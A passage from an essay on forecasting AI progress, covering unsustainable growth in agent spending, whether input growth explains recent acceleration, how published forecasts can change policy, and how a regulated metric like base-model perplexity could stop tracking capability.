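Limits on supply are easier to anticipate, because some current growth rates can't last. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. If that monthly growth continued for a year, the figure would reach about $780,000 a day per researcher. Marcus compares such extrapolations, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling until college. He is right that the growth has to slow, but his argument doesn't establish when, and falling prices could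 delay the slowdown.

The date matters more if spending caused much of the recent acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but laboratories also spend on staff, experiments and running agents. If investors or chip suppliers could no longer support that growth, the trend could slow even while AI systems kept getting better at research.

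A forecast can also affect the progress it predicts. METR's finding at Anthropic led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, according to Mowshowitz, who wants Congress to see the full report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace, and his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, sets out what legislation should contain. Forecasts of rapid progress could also speed it up by attracting investment and staff.

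Suppose a trend puts some dangerous capability 12 months away, and publishing the forecast creates a 30% chance that governments halve the rate of progress after three months. If they do, the remaining nine months of progress take 18, and the capability arrives after 21 months. The forecaster would then look badly wrong even if the trend was right. For fair scoring, the forecaster has to give the date expected under current policy and, separately, the probability that policy changes.

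A trend may also stop tracking capability once regulators use it to set policy. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested the measure could help the industry pace itself. A base model has had only pretraining, and its perplexity is lower when it assigns higher probabilities to the text that comes next. If a regulator limited how fast perplexity could fall, laboratories would have a reason to seek gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which the measure doesn't cover. Perplexity might then fall slowly and smoothly while capability rose faster than the trend indicated, as one would expect from Lucas's argument about policy.
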